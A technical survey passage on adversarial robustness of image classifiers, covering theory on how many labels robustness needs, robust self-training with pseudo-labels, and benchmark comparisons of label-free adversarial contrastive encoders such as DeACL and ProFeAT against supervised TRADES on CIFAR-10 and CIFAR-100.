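AdvCL and DynACL++ try to recover the missing information by clustering. When Luo and colleagues tested their clustering stage on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear probe and AutoAttack, it added 5.62 points of robust accuracy to ACL but only 1.42 to DynACL, which had already weakened its distortions. Much of ACL's gain may therefore come from a final period of training on less distorted pictures rather than from the clusters.

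## What theory says about how many labels robustness needs

How much an encoder loses by training without labels depends partly on how many labels robustness requires in principle. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10. The network classified about 87% of the clean test images correctly. It resisted attacks on nearly all the training images but on only 47% of the test images. The 50,000 training examples were therefore enough to learn the task, but not robustness that carried over to new images. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that robustness needs more data, and they proved it for a very simple kind of data.

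### The two-Gaussian model

In their model a "picture" is a list of $d$ numbers, and there are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each picture is a fixed vector μ, multiplied by the label, plus random noise:

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\mu\|=\sqrt{d}.$$

The classes form two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. A typical coordinate of μ has size 1, while the noise σ in each coordinate may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise in any single coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal, but all the coordinates together still separate the classes well.

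The simplest learner reverses the sign of the examples from class −1 and averages everything, which gives the weights $w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. It then classifies a new picture by the sign of $w^\top x$. With a single labelled example, this classifier already has an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability. To bring the robust error down to 1% as well, when an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. (This holds for ε up to 1/4. Below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough for robustness too.)

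No other learner can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every method has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, about the same as giving the same answer for every picture. For a fixed ε, robust classification therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary classification, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

For a numerical example, let $d$ be 1,000,000, σ be 20 and ε be 0.25, and let every coordinate of μ be 1 or −1. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the exact robust error of a linear classifier in this model:

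$$Q\left(\frac{\mu^\top w}{\sigma\|w\|} - \frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The first fraction is the average distance of a picture from the class boundary, in standard deviations of the noise. The second is the part of that distance that the best attack removes.

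- With one labelled example, the distance is about 2.5, so the ordinary error is $Q(2.5)$, or 0.6%. The attack removes about 10, which changes almost every answer.
- With 40 labelled examples, the distance is about 15.1. No attack can remove more than 12.5, so the robust error is at most $Q(2.58)$, or 0.5%.

One label is enough for ordinary accuracy here, and about 40 are enough for robustness. The number for robustness is well below $\sqrt{d}$, which is 1,000, because ε² is only 1/16 and the constants reduce it further.

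Intuitively, the lower bound holds because a learner's best estimate of each coordinate of μ is still smaller than ε after a few examples. An attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from every picture of the class, leaving the learner with no information to tell the classes apart.

The gap depends on the data and the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also studied pictures whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds every coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. They offer this as a reason why robustness is much easier on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white. The same rounding would not work on colour photographs.

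### Why the extra examples can be unlabelled

In 2019, several groups independently found that the extra examples don't need labels. The general reason is that the stability term in the split behind TRADES needs no labels, so labels are needed only for ordinary accuracy, which takes relatively few. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, proved a bound of this kind for any data, but it doesn't give the number of pictures needed. To get a number, all these groups returned to the two-Gaussian model.

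Carmon and colleagues let ordinary classification take $n_0$ labels instead of one, by setting σ to $(n_0 d)^{1/4}$. Their learner works in three steps:

1. Average the $n_0$ labelled examples as before. The resulting classifier is rough, with an expected ordinary error of at most 1/3, and it isn't robust.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$ to each of $\tilde n$ unlabelled points $\tilde x_i$.
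3. Average the products $\tilde y_i \tilde x_i$ and use the result as the final weights.

A correct pseudo-label contributes +μ to the last average and a wrong one contributes −μ, so

$$\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i\tilde x_i = \gamma\mu + \text{average noise}, \qquad \gamma = \text{share correct} - \text{share wrong}.$$

Wrong labels shrink the signal but don't change its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights. The noise shrinks as the number of points grows, so more points can make up for the wrong labels. If a third of the pseudo-labels in the example above are wrong, γ is 1/3, and the noise must also fall to a third of its former size. That takes nine times as many points, or 360 unlabelled points instead of 40 labelled ones.

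The pseudo-labels depend on the noise, because the rough classifier mislabels exactly those points that noise has carried over its boundary. But they depend on it in only one direction, that of the rough classifier's weights. In the other $d-1$ directions the noise averages out as usual. Some bias can remain in the direction of the weights however many points the learner uses, but it is at most about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or 28 in the example, against a signal of $\gamma\sqrt{d}$, or 333.

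The full theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% from $n_0$ labels and $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\cdot n_0$ unlabelled points, if $d/n_0$ is large enough. The corresponding guarantee for labelled data alone has 4 in place of 288. The proof therefore requires 72 times as many points, but this factor doesn't grow with $d$, and almost none of the points need labels.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved much the same result with a single label and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled points. Zhai and colleagues used no pseudo-labels in their proof. Their learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, which runs approximately along μ, and then uses one labelled point to decide which end belongs to class +1. This is more like pretraining an encoder, because the learner finds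 structure in the unlabelled data before it uses a label. But their guarantee requires on the order of $d$ unlabelled points rather than $\sqrt{d}$, which is far more when $d$ is a million.

### Robust self-training and unsupervised adversarial training

Carmon and colleagues turned the three steps into a method for neural networks, robust self-training. The developer first trains an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled pictures, uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled ones, and then trains a new network adversarially on both sets:

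$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{j} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j).$$

In this formula, the single number $w$ sets how much the pseudo-labelled pictures count. Carmon and colleagues chose TRADES as the robust loss. Like DeACL's teacher, the first classifier doesn't have to be robust, and ordinary training makes it more accurate on the clean pictures it labels.

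They tested how much the true labels would have added on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with 73,000 core training pictures and 531,000 easier extra ones. Against a tuned gradient attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, adversarial training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra pictures raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels, so nearly all of the benefit came from the pictures themselves. But the pseudo-labels were probably very good, because the model that produced them was trained on 73,000 true labels.

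Uesato and colleagues call their version unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), although it too uses some labels. It adds an unlabelled loss to the supervised one. One of the three variants, UAT with online targets (UAT-OT), applies the stability term of TRADES to the unlabelled pictures, but blocks gradients through the clean prediction, so training moves the attacked prediction towards the clean one and not the reverse. Another, UAT with fixed targets (UAT-FT), uses pseudo-labels from a separate classifier trained in the ordinary way on the labelled pictures.

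UAT++ adds the UAT-FT and UAT-OT losses, and it outperformed either one alone. UAT-FT is almost the same as Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, except that it uses the plain adversarial loss instead of TRADES. In UAT-FT, a wrong pseudo-label trains the network towards the wrong class. UAT-OT avoids this problem because it doesn't use pseudo-labels, but it gives less guidance about the class.

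The strength of the training attack matters for unlabelled images, as it does for labelled ones. Zhai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labels and used the network's current predictions as labels for the rest. Robust accuracy under seven-step PGD was 42.48% when they trained with seven-step attacks and 2.27% with single-step attacks.

Uesato and colleagues also tested whether wrong pseudo-labels do as little damage in neural networks as in the two-Gaussian model. They used 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 and deliberately corrupted some of the pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, and it fell by less than 10 points when half were wrong. When the errors came from a weak classifier instead of random changes, a network trained with 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong was still 6.3 points ahead of the best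 method that used no unlabelled pictures. This result doesn't conflict with the theory, because labels that are wrong 48% of the time are far better than chance with ten classes, though they would be nearly worthless with two.

The learner needs more unlabelled pictures when some of them belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues show that if only a share α of the unlabelled points in the two-Gaussian model contain any signal, the number of relevant points must grow by a factor of 1/α. When half the points are irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones and so four times as many altogether. Uesato and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures from the web. Under a strong attack called MultiTargeted, UAT++ reached 53.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200,000 web pictures but only 48.99% with 500,000. They attribute the drop to the larger set's poorer match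 to CIFAR-10.

Robust self-training is still used, often with images from a generative model instead of images from the web. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) keep the method's two stages but select which unlabelled images to use, favouring those near the boundary between classes. They reach almost the same robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times fewer unlabelled images. The theorems don't cover this approach because they assume the points are drawn at random.

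### How far the guarantees reach

The proofs of Carmon and Uesato require pseudo-labels that beat chance by a clear margin. The number of unlabelled points needed grows with $1/\gamma^2$. In the numerical example, pseudo-labels that are wrong 45% of the time would raise that number from 40 to about 4,000, and an error rate of 49% would raise it to about 100,000. At 50%, no number of points would help. This problem doesn't show up in the two-Gaussian model because the first few labels already give a decent classifier, which isn't the case for photographs. Gowal and colleagues question the theorem of Uesato and colleagues because the performance of self-training drops sharply when labels are scarce.

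Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, dropped the Gaussian assumption and allowed any distribution of pictures with two classes. Their result depends on how rich the learner's family of classifiers is. The usual measure of richness, the VC dimension, is the largest number of pictures that the family can label in every possible way. Attias and colleagues use a stricter count, $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$, which also requires each labelling to hold under every permitted change to those pictures. For linear classifiers on vectors of length at most 1, with ℓ2 attacks of size 0.1, the strict count is about 100 regardless of the number of coordinates, $d$, whereas the ordinary VC dimension is $d+1$, or 3,073 for pictures the size of CIFAR-10's.

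Robust learning from labelled and unlabelled pictures needs a number of labels that grows with the strict count, and about as many unlabelled pictures as a supervised method would need labelled ones. The reduction in labels can be arbitrarily large. For any $n$, there are families for which supervised learning needs at least on the order of $n$ labels, while a constant number of labels and on the order of $n$ unlabelled pictures are enough. Ordinary learning has no comparable gap. The algorithm closely resembles robust self-training. It learns a first classifier from the labelled pictures, uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled ones, and gives those to a robust supervised learner. The main difference is that the first stage also counts as a mistake any picture on which an attack could change a candidate classifier's answer.

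These results assume that some classifier in the family has zero robust error. If the best one has robust error η, the algorithm guarantees a robust error of only about 3η from the same small number of labels. With two classes, always predicting the more common class gives a robust error of at most 1/2, so the guarantee is useless once η exceeds 1/6. To get close to η, a learner may need as many labels as the known minimum for supervised learning, even with unlimited unlabelled images. The released TRADES model has 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which suggests that image classifiers are far from zero robust error, although CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the theorem covers only two.

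Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions under different assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) proves that unlabelled data can turn a barely robust learner into a strongly robust one, again given a pseudo-labeller that makes few mistakes on clean examples. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) avoids pseudo-labels. Its learner tries every labelling of the unlabelled pictures that some classifier could satisfy robustly, keeps one classifier for each, and uses the labelled pictures to choose among them. The number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of unlabelled pictures. Nobody could run this procedure on a real image collection, but it shows that unlabelled pictures can narrow the choice of classifier before the learner uses any labels.

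### Theory for encoders

Theorems about self-training don't transfer to encoders like those of RoCL or BYORL, which learn features before they have seen a single class. The closest result that counts labels comes from Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*. They split each picture into two parts, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ numbers. Without labels, the learner first learns to predict the second part from the first. It then uses the labels to fit a linear classifier to that prediction. Write $n_{\text{lab}}$ for the number of labelled examples and $n_{\text{pair}}$ for the number of examples, labelled or not, that include both parts. In the worst case, no method can bring the error closer to the best possible one than the order of

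$$\min\left(\frac{d_1}{n_{\text{lab}}},\;\; \frac{d_2}{n_{\text{lab}}}+\frac{d_1+d_2}{n_{\text{pair}}}\right).$$

If $d_2$ is much smaller than $d_1$, far less has to be learned from labels, and the rest can be learned from unlabelled pairs. The same limit applies with and without an attacker. To reach it in adversarial training, Xing and colleagues combine the learned prediction with pseudo-labels, so their result doesn't rely on the encoder alone. They also assume that $d_1+d_2$ is small compared with the cube root of the number of examples. That root is about 37 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. Carmon and colleagues instead assume many more dimensions than labels.

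For contrastive encoders, Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove that a low contrastive loss under attack leads to a low classification loss under attack. With one negative per picture, the bound is

$$\text{robust classification loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\tau}\big(\text{adversarial contrastive loss} - \tau\,\ell(0)\big) + \text{estimation error}.$$

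Here τ is the chance that two random pictures belong to the same class, which is 0.1 for ten equally common classes. $\ell(0)$ is the loss when the encoder does not distinguish the positive from the negative. The estimation error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

The number of labels does not appear in the bound, because the bound assumes either the best possible linear classifier on top of the encoder or one built from the exact average feature vector of each class. A developer with only 500 labels has neither classifier. Zou and Liu also assume that the two members of a positive pair are independent pictures of the same class. SimCLR and its robust variants make both views from one picture because they have no class labels, so the assumption supplies some of the information that a label would.

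Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, examine which parts of the pretraining loss help the later classifier. They find that the contrastive loss helps on clean pictures as well as attacked ones, and that a term keeping the overall distributions of clean and attacked pictures close together also helps. This supports Jiang and colleagues' decision to train ACL on a clean pair as well as an attacked one.

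## Comparisons with every label available

None of these theorems predicts how robust an encoder trained without labels will be on photographs, so the comparison requires experiments. The simplest design gives both methods all the labels in the last step. Addepalli and colleagues froze each encoder, including one trained with TRADES, and trained a standard linear probe on top. If the probes are equally good, any difference in the results comes from the encoders.

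### Results with ResNet-18

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18. PGD has 20 steps, and every attack has a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (supervised) | 83.74 | 49.35 | 47.60 | 59.07 | 26.22 | 23.14 |
| AP-DPE (2020) | 78.30 | 18.22 | 16.07 | 47.91 | 6.23 | 4.17 |
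| RoCL (2020) | 79.90 | 39.54 | 23.38 | 49.53 | 18.79 | 8.66 |
| ACL (2020) | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 47.51 | 20.97 | 16.33 |
| AdvCL (2021) | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 48.34 | 27.67 | 19.78 |
| DynACL (2023) | 77.41 | – | 45.04 | 45.73 | – | 19.25 |
| DynACL++ (2023) | 79.81 | – | 46.46 | 52.26 | – | 20.05 |
| DeACL, as published (2022) | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 | 52.79 | 30.74 | 20.34 |
| DeACL, rerun (2024) | 80.05 | 52.97 | 48.15 | 51.53 | 30.92 | 21.91 |
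| ProFeAT (2024) | 81.68 | 49.55 | 47.02 | 53.47 | 27.95 | 22.61 |

AP-DPE, an early method, trains the encoder on puzzles made from adversarially perturbed images, such as putting the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. On CIFAR-10, AP-DPE and RoCL had less than half the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES. Four years later, ProFeAT came within 0.6 points of TRADES, and the rerun of DeACL scored half a point higher than TRADES. On CIFAR-100, TRADES beat every label-free encoder, though ProFeAT again came close.

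The two DeACL rows use the same method and network. Addepalli and colleagues replaced the original SimCLR teacher with their own, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.8 points. This gain is larger than the differences between DynACL++, ProFeAT and TRADES, so the order of the top few rows is weak evidence of which method is better.

The figures for the older methods come from earlier papers, which don't quite agree. Fan and colleagues report 28.38% for RoCL under AutoAttack, while Zhang and colleagues (2022) report 23.38%. The other CIFAR-10 figures for RoCL are identical in both papers, so one of these two numbers is probably a misprint. Luo and colleagues ran RoCL and ACL themselves and got 26.12% and 37.62%.

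The best label-free encoders trail supervised ones by more on clean pictures than on attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, ProFeAT is 5.6 points behind TRADES in clean accuracy but only 0.5 behind under AutoAttack. Under attack, TRADES still correctly classifies 39% of the pictures it gets right when clean, and ProFeAT 42%. TRADES splits robust error into natural error and boundary error, and training without labels mainly adds natural error. This comparison probably favors ProFeAT a little, since the pictures that a less accurate classifier still gets right tend to be easier and may also be harder to attack.

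### How weak attacks hide the gap

Testing with 20-step PGD alone would have changed the conclusion, because several self-supervised methods beat TRADES under PGD but not under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, AdvCL leads TRADES by 1.1 points under PGD but trails it by 5.0 under AutoAttack, and the published DeACL goes from 4.6 points ahead to 2.3 behind. On CIFAR-100, AdvCL, ProFeAT and both versions of DeACL beat TRADES under PGD, but none does under AutoAttack.

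TRADES loses 1.8 points between the two attacks on CIFAR-10, while RoCL loses 16. Addepalli and colleagues treat a large drop as a sign of gradient masking and advise against using PGD to rank defences. They write that ProFeAT has less masking than all the other label-free methods in every setting. Their figures support this for most methods on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, ProFeAT drops by 5.3 points, more than ACL's 4.6.

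The choice of attack may also have hidden how much AdvCL depends on the ImageNet encoder behind its pseudo-labels. When Fan and colleagues replaced that encoder with one pretrained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD fell by only 0.35 points, to 50.10%. When Luo and colleagues made the same replacement and tested with AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, slightly below their figure for ACL. The attack may not fully explain the larger drop, because clean accuracy also fell in their run, from 80.85% to 73.23%, but not in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

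### Results with a larger network

Addepalli and colleagues repeated the comparison with WideResNet-34-10 because most supervised work uses larger networks than ResNet-18. Nobody had published results for the label-free methods at this size, so the team ran DeACL and DynACL++ themselves.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
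|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFeAT (2024) | 87.62 | 54.50 | 51.95 | 61.08 | 31.96 | 26.81 |
| TRADES (supervised) | 85.50 | 54.29 | 51.59 | 59.87 | 28.86 | 25.72 |
| DeACL (2022) | 83.83 | 57.09 | 48.85 | 52.92 | 32.66 | 23.82 |
| DynACL++ (2023) | 80.97 | 48.28 | 45.50 | 52.60 | 23.42 | 20.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network adds 4.0 points of AutoAttack accuracy to TRADES but only 0.7 to DeACL, and DynACL++ gets slightly worse. DeACL goes from half a point ahead of TRADES to 2.7 points behind. Under PGD, the order is again reversed, with DeACL 2.8 points ahead. ProFeAT gains 4.9 points from the larger network, so it matches TRADES in robust accuracy, and it is two points more accurate on clean images.

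The ProFeAT paper's explanation is that a larger student copies its teacher's specialised features more closely, which makes the projection head more useful as the network grows. Results from two more networks on CIFAR-100 only partly support this. With ResNet-50, which has about half as many weights as WideResNet-34-10, DeACL reached 23.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and ProFeAT 25.86%. With ViT-B/16, a transformer almost twice the size of WideResNet-34-10, both methods did worse than with ResNet-18, at 17.49% and 21.52%, although the teacher had been trained on ImageNet. Neither network was trained with TRADES.

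### Testing the claim of parity

With the larger network, ProFeAT leads TRADES by 0.36 points on CIFAR-10. ProFeAT's results had a standard deviation of 0.19 over three runs, and the paper gives no such figure for TRADES, so this is a tie. The lead of 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 is probably real for these two encoders.

Earlier papers had also reported a label-free encoder that beat supervised training, by similar margins:

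- AdvCL scored 42.57% on CIFAR-10 against 42.22% for the supervised encoder of Fan and colleagues.
- DynACL++ scored 46.46% against 46.23% for the one of Luo and colleagues.

Both comparisons used ResNet-18, a standard linear probe and AutoAttack, and in both the supervised encoder came from the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The TRADES encoder, at 47.60%, beats both label-free methods. The supervised score rose by more than five points from 2021 to 2024 with the same network and dataset, far more than any of the claimed leads. Training length can affect this score. Luo and colleagues found that plain adversarial training began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12% of its robustness, while DynACL kept improving up to 2,000 epochs.

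ProFeAT's comparison has a similar weakness. Addepalli and colleagues describe their own training in detail but do not report the augmentation, initialisation or tuning used for TRADES. A difference in any of these could affect the comparison.

The most important difference is augmentation. ProFeAT trains its student on images altered by AutoAugment, a set of colour changes, rotations and other distortions chosen by an automatic search. Supervised adversarial training usually uses only small shifts and flips. When ProFeAT's teacher and student both received images with only small shifts, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the GAMA attack fell from 27.41% to 25.29%. ProFeAT then lost its lead over TRADES, which scored between 25.87% and 26.36% under the same attack, apart from one run with a weaker, two-step training attack, which scored 24.49%.

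In fact, most of the gain in robustness comes from augmentation and most of the gain in clean accuracy from the projection head:

| Method (CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10) | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| DeACL with AutoAugment for the student | 52.83 | 27.13 |
| DeACL with the teacher's projection head | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| ProFeAT | 61.05 | 27.41 |

TRADES might not have gained as much from AutoAugment, because strong distortions often harm supervised adversarial training, as the ProFeAT paper points out. RobustBench has one useful pair of entries for CIFAR-100 and WideResNet-34-10. In these, a 2024 method based on a modified Kullback–Leibler loss scored 31.91% without AutoAugment and 32.52% with it, a gain of 0.6 points compared with ProFeAT's 2.1.

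The second difference is that ProFeAT's student starts from the weights of a SimCLR teacher trained for 1,000 epochs. Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that starting DeACL's ResNet-18 student from random weights rather than the teacher's lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 45.31% to 44.63%. The drop is small, but it is twice ProFeAT's lead on CIFAR-10.

Tuning is the third, and the published supervised results are much stronger than the baseline. The TRADES model released in 2019 reached 53.08% under AutoAttack with the same network, although at a marginally smaller budget (0.031 instead of 8/255). Stronger evidence comes from a supervised method that Addepalli, Jain and Babu themselves published in 2022, which makes strong augmentation work in supervised adversarial training. RobustBench lists it for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both of ProFeAT's networks and no extra images. Each cell in the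 table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Network and dataset | ProFeAT (2024) | Supervised method (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.68 / 47.02 | 85.71 / 52.48 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 53.47 / 22.61 | 65.45 / 27.67 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.62 / 51.95 | 88.71 / 57.81 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 61.08 / 26.81 | 68.75 / 31.85 |

The supervised method is more accurate on clean pictures in all four cases and between 5.0 and 5.9 points more robust. Some of this difference may be due to the protocol. The leaderboard tests a supervised network with its original final layer, and a new probe trained on clean pictures might lower the score. Fan and colleagues' supervised encoder scored four points lower on AutoAttack with a probe than with adversarial training of the whole network. The TRADES encoder in ProFeAT's comparison scores 1.5 points below the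 released model, perhaps partly because of the probe. Nobody has frozen the 2022 networks and given them a new probe, so the exact gap between encoders is unknown. Still, matching one TRADES run is a much weaker result than matching supervised adversarial training in general.

ProFeAT's advantage seems clearer when the frozen encoders are moved to another dataset, but one of the supervised scores is oddly low. Addepalli and colleagues trained new probes on STL-10 for WideResNet-34-10 encoders from the CIFAR datasets. Under AutoAttack, ProFeAT beat the supervised encoder by 31.65% to 30.49% when both came from CIFAR-10, and by 19.46% to 11.26% when both came from CIFAR-100. A supervised ResNet-18, a much smaller network, scored 19.54% in the test where the supervised WideResNet scored 11.26%. The ResNet-18 results are also identical to those Fan and colleagues had published for plain adversarial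 training, so they don't come from the stronger TRADES encoder.

### Why a gap arises

Addepalli and colleagues ran the most direct test of what labels contribute by swapping the teacher. All the students in the next table are WideResNet-34-10 networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-100, without labels, to match a frozen teacher. They differ only in which teacher they match or how they match it.

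| Teacher and method | Teacher clean | Student clean | Student robust (GAMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.85 | 50.71 | 24.63 |
| SimCLR, classifier learned from the teacher's | 70.85 | 54.48 | 23.20 |
| SimCLR, with a new projection head on the student | 70.85 | 57.51 | 24.10 |
| TRADES | 59.88 | 54.86 | 27.17 |

The TRADES teacher is 11 points less accurate on clean pictures than the SimCLR teacher, but its student is 4.2 points more accurate and 2.5 points more robust than the SimCLR teacher's student. The TRADES teacher's student also has higher robust accuracy than the TRADES teacher, which reaches 25.89%.

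Addepalli and colleagues explain this by the same mismatch between tasks that led them to add ProFeAT's projection head. Features that help to recognise individual pictures dominate the last layer of a SimCLR teacher, while features that separate classes may be weak there and so get little weight in a cosine-based loss. Suppose the first component of the teacher's vector is 0.95 for every picture, and the second is +0.31 for cats and −0.31 for dogs. A student that outputs (0.95, 0) for both animals has a high cosine with the teacher, about 0.95, but no classifier could tell cats from dogs by its features.

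Their experiments without attacks fit this account. A student of a SimCLR teacher and a student of an ordinary supervised teacher both reached an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with their teachers. However, the SimCLR teacher's student lost six points of accuracy, while the supervised teacher's student lost less than half a point, from 80.86% to 80.40%.

The TRADES teacher was already robust, so the change in robust accuracy after swapping teachers doesn't isolate the effect of labels. It would help to test a teacher trained with labels but without attacks, and another trained with attacks but without labels. The paper tried neither with an adversarially trained student. The other rows of the table show that the student can regain some clean accuracy without a teacher trained on labels. Adding a projection head raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points, more than the TRADES teacher did. Training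 the linear classifier on the teacher, then teaching the student to match the classifier's outputs, raised it by 3.8 points, but neither change improved robustness.

The linear probe accounts for part of the difference in clean accuracy between DeACL and ProFeAT. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, DeACL reached 83.60% with a linear probe and 87.00% with a vote among the ten training images with the nearest feature vectors. ProFeAT reached about 87.4% with either. So DeACL's features contain nearly as much information about the classes as ProFeAT's, but in a form that a linear classifier can't fully use. A more flexible classifier, with two layers trained on clean images, raised ProFeAT's clean accuracy to 89.37% but lowered its robust accuracy under GAMA from 52.24% to 50.00%.

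For the contrastive methods, training settings may matter as much as the missing labels. Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the weight decay in DeACL's adversarial stage. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.31% with a weight decay of 0.0005, which suits supervised adversarial training, and 34.77% with 0.000001, the value used in RoCL and ACL. The difference of about ten points may be smaller in RoCL and ACL themselves.

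Strong augmentation explains much of the deficit on CIFAR-10. Luo and colleagues started from ACL, which was 8.6 points behind their supervised encoder under AutoAttack. Weakening the augmentation to a constant medium level raised ACL from 37.62% to 41.79%. DynACL, which weakens it gradually during training, reached 45.04%, 1.2 points behind the supervised encoder. DynACL also changes the loss weights and adds a slowly updated copy of the encoder, but Luo and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the gradual schedule and the changing weights. On CIFAR-100, DynACL closed less than half the gap, raising ACL from 15.68% to 19.25% against 23.27% for supervised training.

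Severe cropping may explain why this differs from ProFeAT's gains from AutoAugment. The contrast is even sharper in DeACL, where strong distortions in the adversarial stage reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 6.93%. In Luo and colleagues' version, SimCLR's crops can keep as little as a tenth of the picture's area, while ProFeAT's student is trained on nearly the whole picture, distorted by AutoAugment and shifted slightly. The experiments also used different networks and datasets, so this explanation remains a guess.

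A fourth explanation is that contrastive losses push apart pictures of the same class. If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink on CIFAR-100, where far fewer negatives show the same class, but it grows. In the ResNet-18 table, ACL's AutoAttack accuracy is lower than that of TRADES by 18% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100, in relative terms.

Results with different teachers also count against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested DeACL with five kinds of teacher. The two trained with negatives, SimCLR and MoCo v2, produced the most robust students, with 45.31% and 46.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.31% to 44.14% for those trained without negatives. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues found no clear pattern.

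Using negatives in the adversarial stage seems to reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive term to the loss for DeACL's student, the student's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.31% to 34.18% and its clean accuracy from 80.17% to 72.19%. They attribute the drop to the contrastive term in general, and the test can't show whether negatives from the same class caused it.

### The best supervised results

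The strongest supervised networks have much higher robust accuracy than all the encoders above. As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.71% for CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean accuracy, and 42.66% for CIFAR-100, with 75.22% clean accuracy. Both networks are much larger than WideResNet-34-10 and were trained on both real images and images produced by a generative model.

The next table breaks the lead over ProFeAT into steps. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the number of synthetic pictures in brackets.

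| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ProFeAT, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.95 | 26.81 |
| Best supervised WideResNet-34-10 without extra pictures | 58.04 | 32.52 |
| Best supervised WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic pictures | 67.73 (20 million) | 39.18 (50 million) |
| Best supervised network of any size | 73.71 (300 million) | 42.66 (50 million) |

On CIFAR-10, the total lead is 21.8 points. About 6 come from better supervised training on the same pictures, 10 from synthetic pictures, and the last 6 from a larger network and still more pictures. On CIFAR-100, the same three steps add about 6, 7 and 3 points. Synthetic data and larger networks account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the lead. These shares are approximate because the training methods also change between rows, and WideResNet-28-10 is somewhat smaller than WideResNet-34-10.

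A larger network hardly helps without extra training images. Among models trained without them, the best WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench has 57.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the best WideResNet-34-10. Size matters more with 100 million synthetic images. A 2021 method that used them reached 58.50% with an 18-layer network, 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with WideResNet-70-16. The quality of the images also matters. A 2023 method with a better generator reached 70.69% with WideResNet-70-16 and only 50 million synthetic images.

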